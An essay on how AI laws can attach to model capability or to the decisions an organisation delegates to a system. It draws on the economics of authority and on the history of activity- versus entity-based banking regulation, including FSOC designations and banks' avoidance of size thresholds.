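# Regulating AI by the Decisions It Is Delegated or by What the Model Can Do

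## What can a rule about AI attach to?

Every law on artificial intelligence has to define what it covers, and legislators have mostly done so in one of two ways. Some laws cover a model because of what it can do, or because of a rough proxy for that. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Other laws and bills cover a system because of the decisions an organisation delegates to it. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have covered any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance and healthcare (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

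AI agents have made it harder for legislators to choose whether a law should depend on what an AI system is allowed to do or on how capable its underlying model is. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, in pursuit of a goal, with limited human supervision. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes how it orders groceries and books flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. When a language model only writes text, a person has to act on it, but an agent takes the action itself, so someone has to decide beforehand what it may do.

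### Capability, autonomy and authority

Suppose two insurance offices license the same model. In the first, the model drafts letters to policyholders, and a clerk reads each letter before posting it. In the second, it reads the payment records, works out which customers have fallen behind and cancels their policies.

Capability is what a model can do, whether or not anyone has authorised it, and the two offices' systems have the same capability. The second office has given its system more authority, since the system may settle a matter that only staff can settle in the first. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. The second office could have a manager confirm every cancellation, or let the system run overnight and look at the totals in the morning. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, makes the same distinction between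 authority, which determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy, which determines how independently it makes them.

An agent can be highly autonomous and have almost no power to affect anything. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs continuously in the background with nobody watching. The paper also sketches how a developer could run an agent at five levels of autonomy while keeping the model, its tools, its computer and the user's request the same. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. In the middle, the agent plans and consults the user as it works. At the highest, the user only observes. These are design sketches, not experiments, but they show that a developer can choose the level of autonomy separately from the model.

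Companies have started to assess what an AI system can do separately from what it is permitted to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil give each system a grade for capability and another for permission. The capability grade only sets an upper limit on the permission grade. Within that limit, the company considers the possible damage, who would answer for it, and whether anyone could undo the action. For example, it is easy to reverse a coding agent's change to a stored program, but not a command sent to an industrial chemical process. Zheng and colleagues compare this to employment, where a person may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first.

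Autonomy and capability are easier to separate in definition than in measurement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a regulator who asked for an autonomy score would often get a capability score labelled as autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may also have technical access that goes beyond its authorisation. The effect of a written restriction therefore depends on the controls that enforce it. If the letter-drafting system in the first office holds a password to the policy database, it can cancel policies even if it is authorised only to draft letters.

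### Decision rights, and who really decides

A decision right is the authority an organisation gives a person or a system to settle a particular kind of matter. The term comes from the economics of the firm. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling reasoned that knowledge is hard to pass up a hierarchy, so organisations gain by giving decision rights to the people who already have it. Those people have interests of their own, so the organisation also needs some means of control.

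To be useful to a regulator, a decision right has to be as specific as "may cancel a household policy after two missed payments", rather than a job description like "handles lapsed accounts". It also helps to break a decision into steps, as the economists Fama and Jensen did when they separated proposing and carrying out a decision from approving and monitoring it. An organisation can hand over some steps and keep the rest. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) does this for an imagined hospital system that prepares patients for discharge. The system may read charts and compare medication lists without asking, and it may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it must never sign a discharge order or alter a standing prescription.

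Such a scheme depends on the clinician actually deciding. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Its mathematical model shows how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority.

A supervisor and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at the outset. At least one would be bad enough for each of them that neither would pick blindly. By spending effort, the supervisor learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. A supervisor who has learned the facts picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If she has not and the subordinate has, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures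 how well their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The second term is the important one. If an uninformed supervisor refuses the proposal, she gets nothing, and if she substitutes a guess, she may choose the disastrous project. Approving gets her a positive payoff, *αB*, so she approves. She need not be lazy or careless to do this, because it is her best move given what she knows. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If he always knows the facts and she has time to learn them in one case out of ten, he decides the other nine, although she formally approves them.

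The more matters a supervisor oversees, the more burdensome each further hour of investigation becomes, so *E* falls and she endorses more proposals that she would have rejected had she understood them. Aghion and Tirole find that urgency has the same effect. They also find that overload has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects to get his way puts more effort into finding good projects.

Not all of this carries over to AI. The benefit depends on a subordinate who works harder when he expects to prevail, and there is little reason to expect that of software. The overload result needs only a reviewer with limited time and a system that knows more about the case than she does, and many offices meet both conditions. The weak point is *α*, because the model assumes the supervisor knows that her subordinate's proposals are good for her on average. A manager who approves an AI system's proposals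 on the same reasoning may have no sound basis for that belief.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI, arguing that a system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers it crucial to human oversight to know how many agents one expert can supervise without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Review is nominal when a person approves decisions without examining them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that to avoid this, reviewers need adequate information, competence and time, and a practical ability to refuse.

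In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded supervisor can keep some control in two ways. She can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that rules out the worst option. Or she can let him act and step in afterwards, which makes sense only if the loss is larger than the cost of reversing his action.

### Triggers and duties

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a firm, model or system under the rule. Often it is a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert working group for the state, defines as a comparison between a measured quantity and a set value. AI laws and proposals have used three main kinds of trigger.

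Whether a capability-based rule applies depends on what a model can do, or on a proxy for it. A regulator could cover any model that scores above some level on tests of finding software vulnerabilities. In practice, legislators have preferred to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, because it is easier to count. A decision-based rule applies when a system makes or substantially shapes a certain kind of decision, as in the Texas bill. A rule can also attach to a company, either the developer that builds the model or the deployer that uses a system built on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach for the most advanced AI and offer sample wording that would cover anyone spending more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable models. Banking regulators have long argued over a related choice, between regulating an activity whoever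 performs it and regulating the firm as a whole. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring, from inside the model, how rigidly, independently and persistently it pursues goals, but they have yet to show that the measurement works.

What triggers a rule and what the rule requires are separate choices. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations. The trigger is a fact about a model, but the duties could cover the whole company, including how it vets staff, how it guards secret algorithms, and whether it has quietly abolished an internal safety committee. A rule could also be triggered by a company's spending and require it to publish, for every model it offers, a document setting out how that model should behave. California's frontier AI law combines both kinds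 of trigger. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a "large frontier developer" must meet a computing-power test for its model and have had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Much of the disagreement about triggers is really about the duties they impose. A small company that objects to a threshold usually objects to the duties that apply above it, and Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, note that moving the threshold is often a poor remedy. Lighter duties or a full exemption for some firms may work better. The duties also determine how exact the trigger has to be, because a crude trigger does much less harm when it leads only to a notification than when it leads to a ban. Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter, which would require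 a developer to notify the government and test its model. The test results would then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

### What makes a trigger good

Heim and Koessler, the California working group, and Arnold and Bernardo each list the properties of a good trigger, and their lists overlap enough to yield four tests. A trigger should track the harm, be observable by a regulator, be hard to manipulate, and stay accurate as technology and business change.

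How well a trigger matches the harm depends on which harm the legislator wants to prevent. Training compute is almost useless for predicting whether an insurer will cancel policies wrongly, because the office that writes letters and the office that cancels policies use the same model. It is more useful for predicting whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, because that danger comes from what the model can do and exists wherever the model is available. The California working group therefore advises legislators to start with the purpose of the rule and then choose a threshold that suits it.

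The things a rule can attach to become observable at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts but can test the model only once it exists, and nobody can measure the effect on the public until after release. A duty about how to train a model is of little use if the developer discovers a year after training that it applies. Who can observe these things also varies. Cloud providers can confirm how much computing a customer used, but a delegated decision happens inside the deployer's business, where outsiders may see only the result. The working group cites experience in New York as a warning that if firms decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not.

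The sources disagree about how easily developers could evade each trigger. Heim and Koessler considered training compute hard to evade, since a developer that uses less of it will generally end up with a weaker and so less dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a counterexample, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics because it used more computing on each question after training. They also warn that if harmful capabilities were the trigger, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A company could evade the trigger they prefer by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but they expect courts to catch this with the tests of common control that banking law already uses.

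Any fixed number in a rule is hard to keep accurate over time. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering the systems its drafters had in mind. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base rules on company spending, partly because it changes more slowly than model design. Kinds of decision seem more durable still, since people will be applying for loans and jobs for a long time, but it is hard to define what counts as part of a decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the Texas bill as defining a decision so broadly that an employer who used a language model to help draft a job advertisement might have had to write an impact assessment.

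No trigger passes all four tests. The measures closest to harm tend to be available late and open to dispute, while the ones a regulator can check early are proxies for harm.

### Two cases that pull apart

Oversight can attach to the decisions an organisation delegates or to what the model can do. The choice matters only when the model's authority changes without its capability, or the reverse.

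In the first case, the system's authority grows while the model stays the same. The letter-drafting office lets its system send routine letters without anyone reading them, later lets it grant extensions on late payments, and eventually has it cancel policies. Nobody has retrained the model, so nothing triggers a rule based on training compute or test scores. A decision-based rule would apply from the first cancellation, but only if somebody noticed that the system was now making that decision. Its authority can grow this way without anyone formally approving it.

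In the second case, the model improves but its authority stays the same. For example, a hospital might replace the model in its discharge system with a stronger one without changing the list of permitted actions. Arora and colleagues would still require the hospital to retest the system's accuracy and to check again that it stays within its authority and hands cases back to a clinician when it should. A decision-based rule would require none of this if its duties applied only when the list of delegated decisions changed.

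In Aghion and Tirole's mathematics, a supervisor's gain from investigating a case herself is (1 − *αe*)*B*, which shrinks as the proposals she receives become better informed. This suggests a further concern, that as the model improves, the clinician gains less from checking its drafts and the drafts more often determine the decision, even though the hospital's formal decision rights have not changed.

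## What does banking mean by regulating activities or entities?

Writers on AI policy have borrowed the terms "activity-based" and "entity-based" from finance, where people have long used them loosely. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, aim to define them exactly. They define an activity-based rule as one that constrains a single activity on its own, and an entity-based rule as one that constrains a combination of activities within one firm. They are concerned with financial stability, meaning whether lending, payments and similar services keep working under stress, and leave aside rules that protect individual customers from unfair treatment.

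### One rule of each kind

A cap on the loan-to-value ratio limits how much a lender may lend against a property. If the cap is 80%, the largest loan allowed on a $400,000 house is $320,000, and the buyer has to pay the other $80,000. If the borrower later stops paying and the house has lost 15% of its value, the lender can still sell it for $340,000 and recover the loan. The cap is activity-based because the calculation uses only the loan and the house. The limit is the same for a bank, an insurer or an online lender, whatever else the lender does and wherever its money comes from.

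A minimum capital ratio requires a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's. The calculation weights each asset by its riskiness. Suppose a bank has $600 million of business loans, which count in full, and $800 million of mortgages, which count at half. Its risk-weighted assets are $600 million plus $400 million, or $1 billion, so a minimum ratio of 8% requires $80 million of capital. If the bank then sells $200 million of mortgages and lends the money to businesses, its risk-weighted assets rise to $1.1 billion and it needs $88 million. The requirement rises because the mix of loans has changed, even though the bank is no larger and every loan may be sound. Borio and colleagues classify the ratio as entity-based because it links what the bank lends to how the bank funds itself.

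Borio and colleagues classify a rule by what it constrains, not by what triggers it. They note that loan-to-value caps may in practice apply only to banks, which creates an incentive to move mortgage business to other lenders. Such a cap is still activity-based, because it constrains one activity even though it is triggered by the type of firm. Regulators raise the "countercyclical" capital buffer when lending across the whole economy grows too fast, but the buffer is entity-based because each bank has to hold the extra capital against its whole balance sheet.

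### Choosing between them

Borio and colleagues favour an activity-based rule if an activity can break down while the firms that perform it survive, provided that a regulator can constrain the activity effectively without looking at the rest of the firm. They favour an entity-based rule if the activity breaks down because a firm fails, where failure includes insolvency and any other disruption to the firm that could affect financial stability.

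Derivatives trading shows how an activity can be damaged even when the firms doing it survive. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Traders have to post collateral, known as margin, and post more when prices swing. Each firm then holds on to its cash, which protects the firm but can damage trading as a whole. Borio and colleagues cite March 2020 as a recent example. A regulator could tie margin to the overall level of derivatives trading, so that traders post more in calm periods. That rule would need no information about any trader's balance sheet.

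Leverage is the size of a firm's assets relative to its capital. Liquidity mismatch is the gap between how soon the firm's debts fall due and how quickly it can sell its assets. Two lenders can each hold $100 million of mortgages, all within the 80% cap, and still differ in both. The first might have $20 million of capital and $80 million borrowed for ten years, while the second has $4 million of capital and $96 million borrowed overnight, which it must renew every day.

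If the mortgages lose 5% of their value, the first lender still has $15 million of capital and the second is insolvent. The second can also fail even if every homeowner pays on time. If half of its overnight creditors want their money back, it must raise $48 million at once. If a quick sale brings only 90 cents on the dollar, it has to sell about $53.3 million of mortgages and loses $5.3 million, which is more than its capital. Creditors who foresee this will rush to withdraw first, causing the lender to fail.

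The two lenders' mortgages are identical, so a rule about mortgage lending alone could not distinguish between them. The danger comes from combining ordinary lending with a particular way of borrowing, so the rule has to cover both sides of the firm's balance sheet. Borio and colleagues therefore put entity-based rules at the core of financial stability regulation. They would still keep the loan-to-value cap alongside the capital ratio, because the cap limits the loss on each bad loan and the ratio helps the lender survive the remaining losses.

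Their analysis also casts doubt on the popular slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation", whose supporters usually assume that activity-based rules treat competitors equally. An activity-based rule designed to protect the financial system should set stricter operating standards for a company that handles most of a country's payments than for a small rival, because more depends on the larger company. Such a rule would put the larger company at a disadvantage. *Fintech regulation* (2021), another paper from the Bank for International Settlements, similarly finds little room to equalise requirements across firms without damaging more important policy goals.

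### When business moves

A regulator also has to consider where business will go once a rule applies. In a 2014 discussion of shadow banking (roughly, bank-like lending by firms that are not banks), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) illustrated this with a grid of three types of firm and four types of activity. The table below marks the cells that two narrow rules would cover, an entity-based one for firms of type E2 and an activity-based one for activity A3.

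| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E1** | neither | neither | activity rule | neither |
| **E2** | entity rule | entity rule | both | entity rule |
| **E3** | neither | neither | activity rule | neither |

If mortgage lending moves from banks to insurers, a rule for banks no longer covers it, but a rule for mortgages still does. If insurers then switch from mortgages to leases under which the tenant gradually buys the house, the rule for mortgages doesn't cover those leases, even though they have much the same economic effect.

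The IMF concluded that effective regulation must cover both activities and entities. One rule of each kind is not enough, because the two rules in the grid together cover six of the twelve cells, and neither covers an insurer that offers the leases. Combining the approaches closes gaps only if each is broad enough, and regulators must keep adding rows and columns as firms invent new products.

### Complements or substitutes

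The 2008 financial crisis made this a political argument in the United States. Several firms at its centre, including the insurer AIG and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, were not commercial banks. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of the main financial regulators. FSOC can designate a nonbank firm as a potential threat to financial stability, which puts the firm under Federal Reserve supervision, with capital and liquidity requirements and stress tests. It can also recommend that another regulator adopt stricter rules for a risky activity, but that regulator can decline.

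Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019) argue in *Regulating Entities and Activities* that a country needs both kinds of regulation. They cite the firms that got into trouble in 2008. AIG nearly failed because its derivatives business and its securities lending made each other's problems worse. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers used several types of short-term borrowing to pay for mortgage securities that were hard to sell. A regulator who examined one activity at a time could have found each one tolerable. The regulator also could not simply restrict short-term borrowing, because it takes many forms, and a contract that requires a firm to post more collateral can drain its cash without being a loan.

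The three law professors see a separate purpose for activity-based rules. If many firms hold the same type of asset and sell it at the same time, its price can collapse and make other holders insolvent. Designating any one of the sellers would not help, because none of them has to be large, or even in difficulty, for this to happen. An activity-based rule can reach all of them. It can also reduce the incentive to move business to the most lightly supervised firms.

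Their argument is weaker where they claim that regulators can identify a dangerous firm much more easily than a dangerous activity, because they also write that there is no consensus on how to identify dangerous nonbank firms. Their point about combinations does not depend on this claim and agrees with the analysis by Borio and colleagues.

Insurers and other financial companies have generally wanted activity-based rules instead of designation. MetLife's chief executive urged the council to take the activity-based approach before it designated his company. Kress and colleagues record the main objections to designation from industry and its allies. Critics argued that a designated insurer has to compete with rivals that sell the same products under lighter rules, and that the Federal Reserve, which mostly supervises banks, might impose bank-style requirements on a business that works differently.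 They also called the designation process opaque and arbitrary, and said that under an activity-based rule every firm would know how to reduce its risk.

The economics blog Money and Banking (2017) argued for activity-based rules on grounds of safety rather than fairness to the companies. Regulating by legal form, for example by raising capital requirements for banks because of their size, may push risk elsewhere in the financial system without making the whole any safer. The IMF's grid supports this objection to rules for banks alone. The objection is weaker against designation, because the council can designate a nonbank financial firm whatever type of licence it holds. The complaint about unequal competition is weaker still if the designated firm really is more dangerous, because the rule is then meant to treat that firm more strictly.

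Activity-based rules are also hard to apply in the United States. Kress and colleagues point out that such a rule works best when one regulator has authority over everyone who performs the activity. American financial regulation divides that authority among many federal and state agencies, mostly according to a firm's licence. The council cannot act as the single regulator because it can only make recommendations.

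### How the council changed its mind

The council focused on firms at first. In 2013 it designated two insurers, AIG and Prudential Financial, and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. It added MetLife in 2014. It used its power over activities once in this period, in 2012, when it proposed reforms for money market funds, which invest in low-risk, short-term debt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then adopted its own, milder reforms.

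MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, ruling it arbitrary and capricious. The council had not considered how likely MetLife was to get into financial distress or estimated the losses its trading partners would suffer. Kress and colleagues think the court's demands were impossible to meet, because nonbank firms had hardly ever caused a systemic crisis before 2008, leaving too few cases to support a statistical forecast. They also argue that the statute requires the council to assume the firm is in distress and then assess what would follow.

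The council unanimously released GE Capital from designation in 2016, after the company shrank by more than half and simplified its business. This is the best evidence that designation can change a firm's behaviour, because GE Capital reduced its risk so that it could escape designation. The council released AIG in 2017 by six votes to three, dropped its appeal in the MetLife case in January 2018 and released Prudential, the last designated nonbank firm, later that year.

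In December 2019 the council unanimously adopted guidance that put activities first, according to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). The council would designate a firm only if regulators could not or did not deal with the risk through an activity-based approach, and it expected to do so rarely. Before any designation it would compare costs with benefits and assess how likely the firm was to fall into distress. On 3 November 2023, after a change of administration, the members voted unanimously to revise the guidance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023). The new version dropped the priority for activities, the cost-benefit test and the assessment of how likely a firm was to fall into distress.

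The council proposed to restore all three in March 2026. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), it would first look for risky products and practices across the financial system and work with existing regulators to address them. In some cases it would write to an agency and ask for a written reply by a set date on what the agency intended to do. To designate a firm, the council would have to find a threat of "severe damage" to the broader economy, a higher bar than in 2023. It would also treat obstacles to economic growth as a possible source of financial risk, which Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describe as new. The proposal takes a middle position on the question that decided the MetLife case. The council would assess the likelihood of distress when weighing the benefits of designation, but would not have to show that distress was reasonably likely, because the failure of financial companies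 is so hard to predict.

SEC Chair Paul Atkins had already called nonbank designation "misguided from the start", in remarks that appear in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance*. He feared an activist council could use it to punish companies. But Public Citizen, the Sierra Club and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund objected in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms.

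The proposal does not appear to have been finalised as of early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance still applies. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's 15 July meeting, members would continue to work toward finalising it. At the next reported meeting, on 29 September, the council discussed household finances and bank supervision and approved its budget (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

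In practice, the changes in guidance have made little difference to firms. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations had not met in the five years under review, although its charter requires it to meet every quarter. The Financial Stability Oversight Council explained that it had identified no company to consider. The 2023 guidance made designation easier on paper, but the council still designated no companies. Activity-based regulation did not replace designation either, at least at first. Kress and colleagues found that the council issued no new recommendations about activities between the Treasury's call for an activity-based approach in 2017 and their article in 2019.

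### How far the comparison with AI holds

A decision that an organisation delegates to an AI system resembles a financial activity. Many firms make the same kind of decision, and a regulator can describe it without describing the firm. It can also go wrong while the firm prospers. If an insurer's system wrongly cancels ten thousand policies, the insurer may still report a profit even though the customers lose their cover. Requiring the insurer to hold more capital would do little for those customers. By the criterion of Borio and colleagues, the regulator should regulate cancellations themselves, perhaps by requiring notice and a right of appeal.

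The resemblance is incomplete, however, because an activity-based rule in finance can apply to anyone who performs the activity, whereas a decision-based rule for AI applies only when a system makes or substantially shapes the decision. A firm can therefore avoid the rule while continuing the activity, for example by having an employee sign each cancellation. The IMF's grid has no cell for this case, because neither the firm nor the activity has changed.

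Delegated decisions can also combine within a firm, as lending and borrowing do. Suppose the insurer uses one system to identify missed payments, cancel policies and answer complaints. If the system misreads the payment records, it will cancel the wrong policies and then reject the complaints based on the same records. The insurer may still give proper notice of every cancellation and reply promptly to every complaint. The danger comes from giving all three decisions to one system. The lesson of AIG is that someone has to examine such decisions together, which would require a duty on the insurer as a whole.

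An AI company resembles a financial entity because its security and staffing affect every model it builds. But capital and liquidity rules exist mainly to stop firms from failing, and a financially healthy developer can still release a model that helps people break into computer networks. A developer's reserves could not undo such an attack in the way that shareholders' money can cover a bank's losses on bad loans.

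American law has a closer parallel in the Dodd-Frank Act, which also allows the council to designate a firm because the nature, scale or mix of its activities could threaten financial stability, even if the firm is not in distress. The council based none of its four designations on this provision, so there is almost no experience to draw on.

The entity-based criterion, whether one firm's failure could bring an activity down, fits AI best where many businesses depend on one supplier. Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Big tech regulation*, observe that financial institutions rely heavily on cloud computing from a few technology companies, so an operational failure at one of those companies could affect the whole system. Insurers that all use one developer's model would be in a similar position, because decisions would stop at all of them if the developer's service stopped.

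Model capability fits neither category. A model's ability to find software vulnerabilities is not an activity, because the model has it before anyone uses the model. It is also not a combination of activities within a firm, because the same model may run inside thousands of firms, and on people's home computers if its developer publishes it for download. A hospital that upgrades the model in its discharge system stays in the same cell of the IMF's grid, although the risk may change. The grid would need a third dimension for the model to record the difference.

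The closest parallel in finance may be many firms holding the same asset. If hundreds of insurers, none large enough to matter alone, use a model with the same flaw, they will make the same mistakes at about the same time. Kress and colleagues would use an activity-based rule for this kind of problem. With AI, the shared model could also be tested once, at the developer, before the insurers start using it.

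Anyone who uses banking as an analogy for AI therefore has to explain which part of the analogy supports their conclusion. "Same activity, same regulation" is a reasonable guide when a rule about the decision can prevent the harm by itself, as it might with wrongful cancellations. It is little help against a criminal who uses a model to attack a network, since no organisation delegated that decision and the criminal will not obey a rule about it. The case for regulating banks as whole firms supports company-wide duties where risks combine inside an AI company, but it does not establish that those duties would catch a dangerous model. Banking offers no direct evidence for or against a capability-based rule, because the debate over regulating activities or entities was not about capabilities.

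The council's record is more useful as a warning about the order in which rules apply and what triggers them. Its 2019 guidance reserved designation for cases where activity-based measures had failed, but the council could not write those measures itself. An AI law that kept rules for models or companies in reserve would carry the same risk if no agency could regulate delegated decisions across all sectors. Designation also requires officials to name a particular firm and defend the choice, and MetLife defeated its designation in court. A fixed threshold, such as the revenue test in California's frontier AI law, avoids that dispute but doesn't take into account whether the particular company is dangerous.

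## How have financial firms avoided each kind of rule?

With a fixed threshold, a firm also knows exactly how large it can grow before a rule applies. Economists call it regulatory arbitrage when a firm rearranges its business to escape a rule but keeps the profits, and often the risks that prompted the rule. Financial firms have done this with both kinds of rule, and regulators have tried several fixes, with mixed results.

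### Staying below a size threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act tied many duties to a bank's total assets. At $10 billion, a bank came under Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervision, had to run yearly stress tests and earned less from each debit card payment. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, reports that at $50 billion the Federal Reserve added capital, leverage and liquidity requirements and required an annual "living will", a plan for winding the company up. Stricter capital and liquidity rules applied at $250 billion.

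Suppose a bank has $9.9 billion of assets and earns 1% a year on new loans after other expenses. Duties that begin at $10 billion of assets would cost it $10 million a year. If it lends another $200 million, it crosses the threshold, earning $2 million but adding $10 million of costs. It would need $1 billion of new loans to break even, so it should either stay below the threshold or cross it by a wide margin.

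Banks have both slowed their growth below regulatory size thresholds and sped up when crossing them. An event study in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018), which inferred investors' expectations from share prices around a piece of news, implied higher net regulatory costs for banks above the thresholds. The paper also found that banks just below them increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on some lending, so that the growth they did allow earned more. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* found that banks slowed down as they approached $10 billion in assets, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then sped up as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks.

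Regulators can also check the industry's complaints about the cost of regulation by looking at how many banks cluster below a threshold. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) models banks as giving up profitable growth to avoid regulation, so the more growth they give up, the more the regulation must cost them. It finds that the costs of Dodd-Frank were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks themselves estimated.

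Holding back growth to stay under an asset threshold is a fairly mild form of avoidance, because the bank really is smaller. The public loses some lending, but the bank has not hidden a risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes asset thresholds as objective, transparent and hard to manipulate, and attributes the problem to the "cliff" that a single cut-off creates.

The fix was to add requirements in steps as banks grew. Congress raised the main thresholds in 2018, and in 2019 regulators replaced the single category of banks above $50 billion with four categories, each adding a smaller set of requirements. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*, which covers 2016 to 2023, found that fewer banks clustered just below the threshold afterwards. But regulators achieved this partly by requiring less of mid-sized banks. Silicon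 Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets and was in the lightest of the four categories when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the new framework was partly responsible for weak supervision.

### Shrinking at year-end

The largest banks cannot realistically stay small, but they can look smaller on the day they are measured. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gives each large bank a score for how much damage its failure could do to the world's financial system. The score depends on the bank's share of worldwide totals, such as those for derivatives and for lending between financial firms. Banks with high scores are called global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and must hold extra capital.

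The extra requirement rises in steps. A bank with a score from 130 to 229 must hold additional capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and a bank with a score from 230 to 329 must hold 1.5%. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 235 needs an extra $7.5 billion. If it reduces its score to 225, it needs only $5 billion.

Banks reported their figures only for the end of the business year, so a bank could lower its score by cutting its activity in December and restoring it in January (Naylor 2024). Accountants call this window dressing. It also raises the scores of banks that do nothing, because each score depends on the bank's share of the total. If five banks each hold $100 billion of derivatives, each has a 20% share. If one of them cuts its holdings to $60 billion for the reporting date, its share falls to 13%, and the other four rise to almost 22%.

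In October 2018, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues at the European Central Bank asked in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* whether the rules for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) encouraged window-dressing. Their later paper, *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), found that these banks lowered their capital requirements by cutting a range of activities at year-end. The cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain or could adjust their balance sheets more easily. It also warned that markets may work less well at year-end if large banks withdraw services at the same time.

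Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated the systemic importance scores of a large sample of European Union banks every quarter to compare December with the rest of the year. The year-end drops in scores were large enough for some global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) to reduce their extra capital or escape designation. Banks lowered their scores mainly by reducing their derivatives and their lending to and borrowing from other financial firms.

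All banks tend to shrink somewhat in December, so a fall in the figures does not by itself prove avoidance. Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, therefore compared G-SIBs with other banks around the world. G-SIBs cut the relevant exposures by roughly twice as much as the other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest among banks near a step in the requirements or already subject to a high requirement. Basel Committee research attributed about half of G-SIBs' year-end contractions to window dressing, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

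In March 2024 the committee proposed to replace the year-end figure with an average over the year. How well this works depends on how often banks take the measurement. If a bank normally holds $100 billion of derivatives and cuts them to $60 billion for the last day of December, an average of four quarter-ends gives $90 billion, an average of twelve month-ends gives $96.7 billion, and a daily average gives $99.9 billion, so only the daily average removes almost all the benefit of the cut.

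Experience with the leverage ratio, a simpler capital requirement, supports averaging. American banks calculate it from their average assets over the quarter, while European banks long used the quarter-end figure. European banks cut their short-term lending against securities sharply at quarter-ends, while American banks cut theirs much less.

### Choosing a supervisor or a corporate form

State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, but the federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was responsible for the group as a whole because AIG also owned a small savings bank. The OTS mainly oversaw savings banks. It was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it lost income whenever a firm left. By the end of 2007, AIG's derivatives unit had sold protection against default on more than $500 billion of debt. OTS officials admitted in 2009 that they had underestimated the danger.

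AIG may have wanted a savings bank for ordinary business reasons. The mortgage lender Countrywide chose its supervisor more directly when it converted its national bank into a savings bank in March 2007. The conversion replaced the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) with the OTS.

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act and divided its work among the remaining bank regulators. It also restricted when a troubled bank can change its charter, the licence that determines who supervises it. American banks can no longer choose the OTS, the most notorious option, but they can still choose between a state and a national charter.

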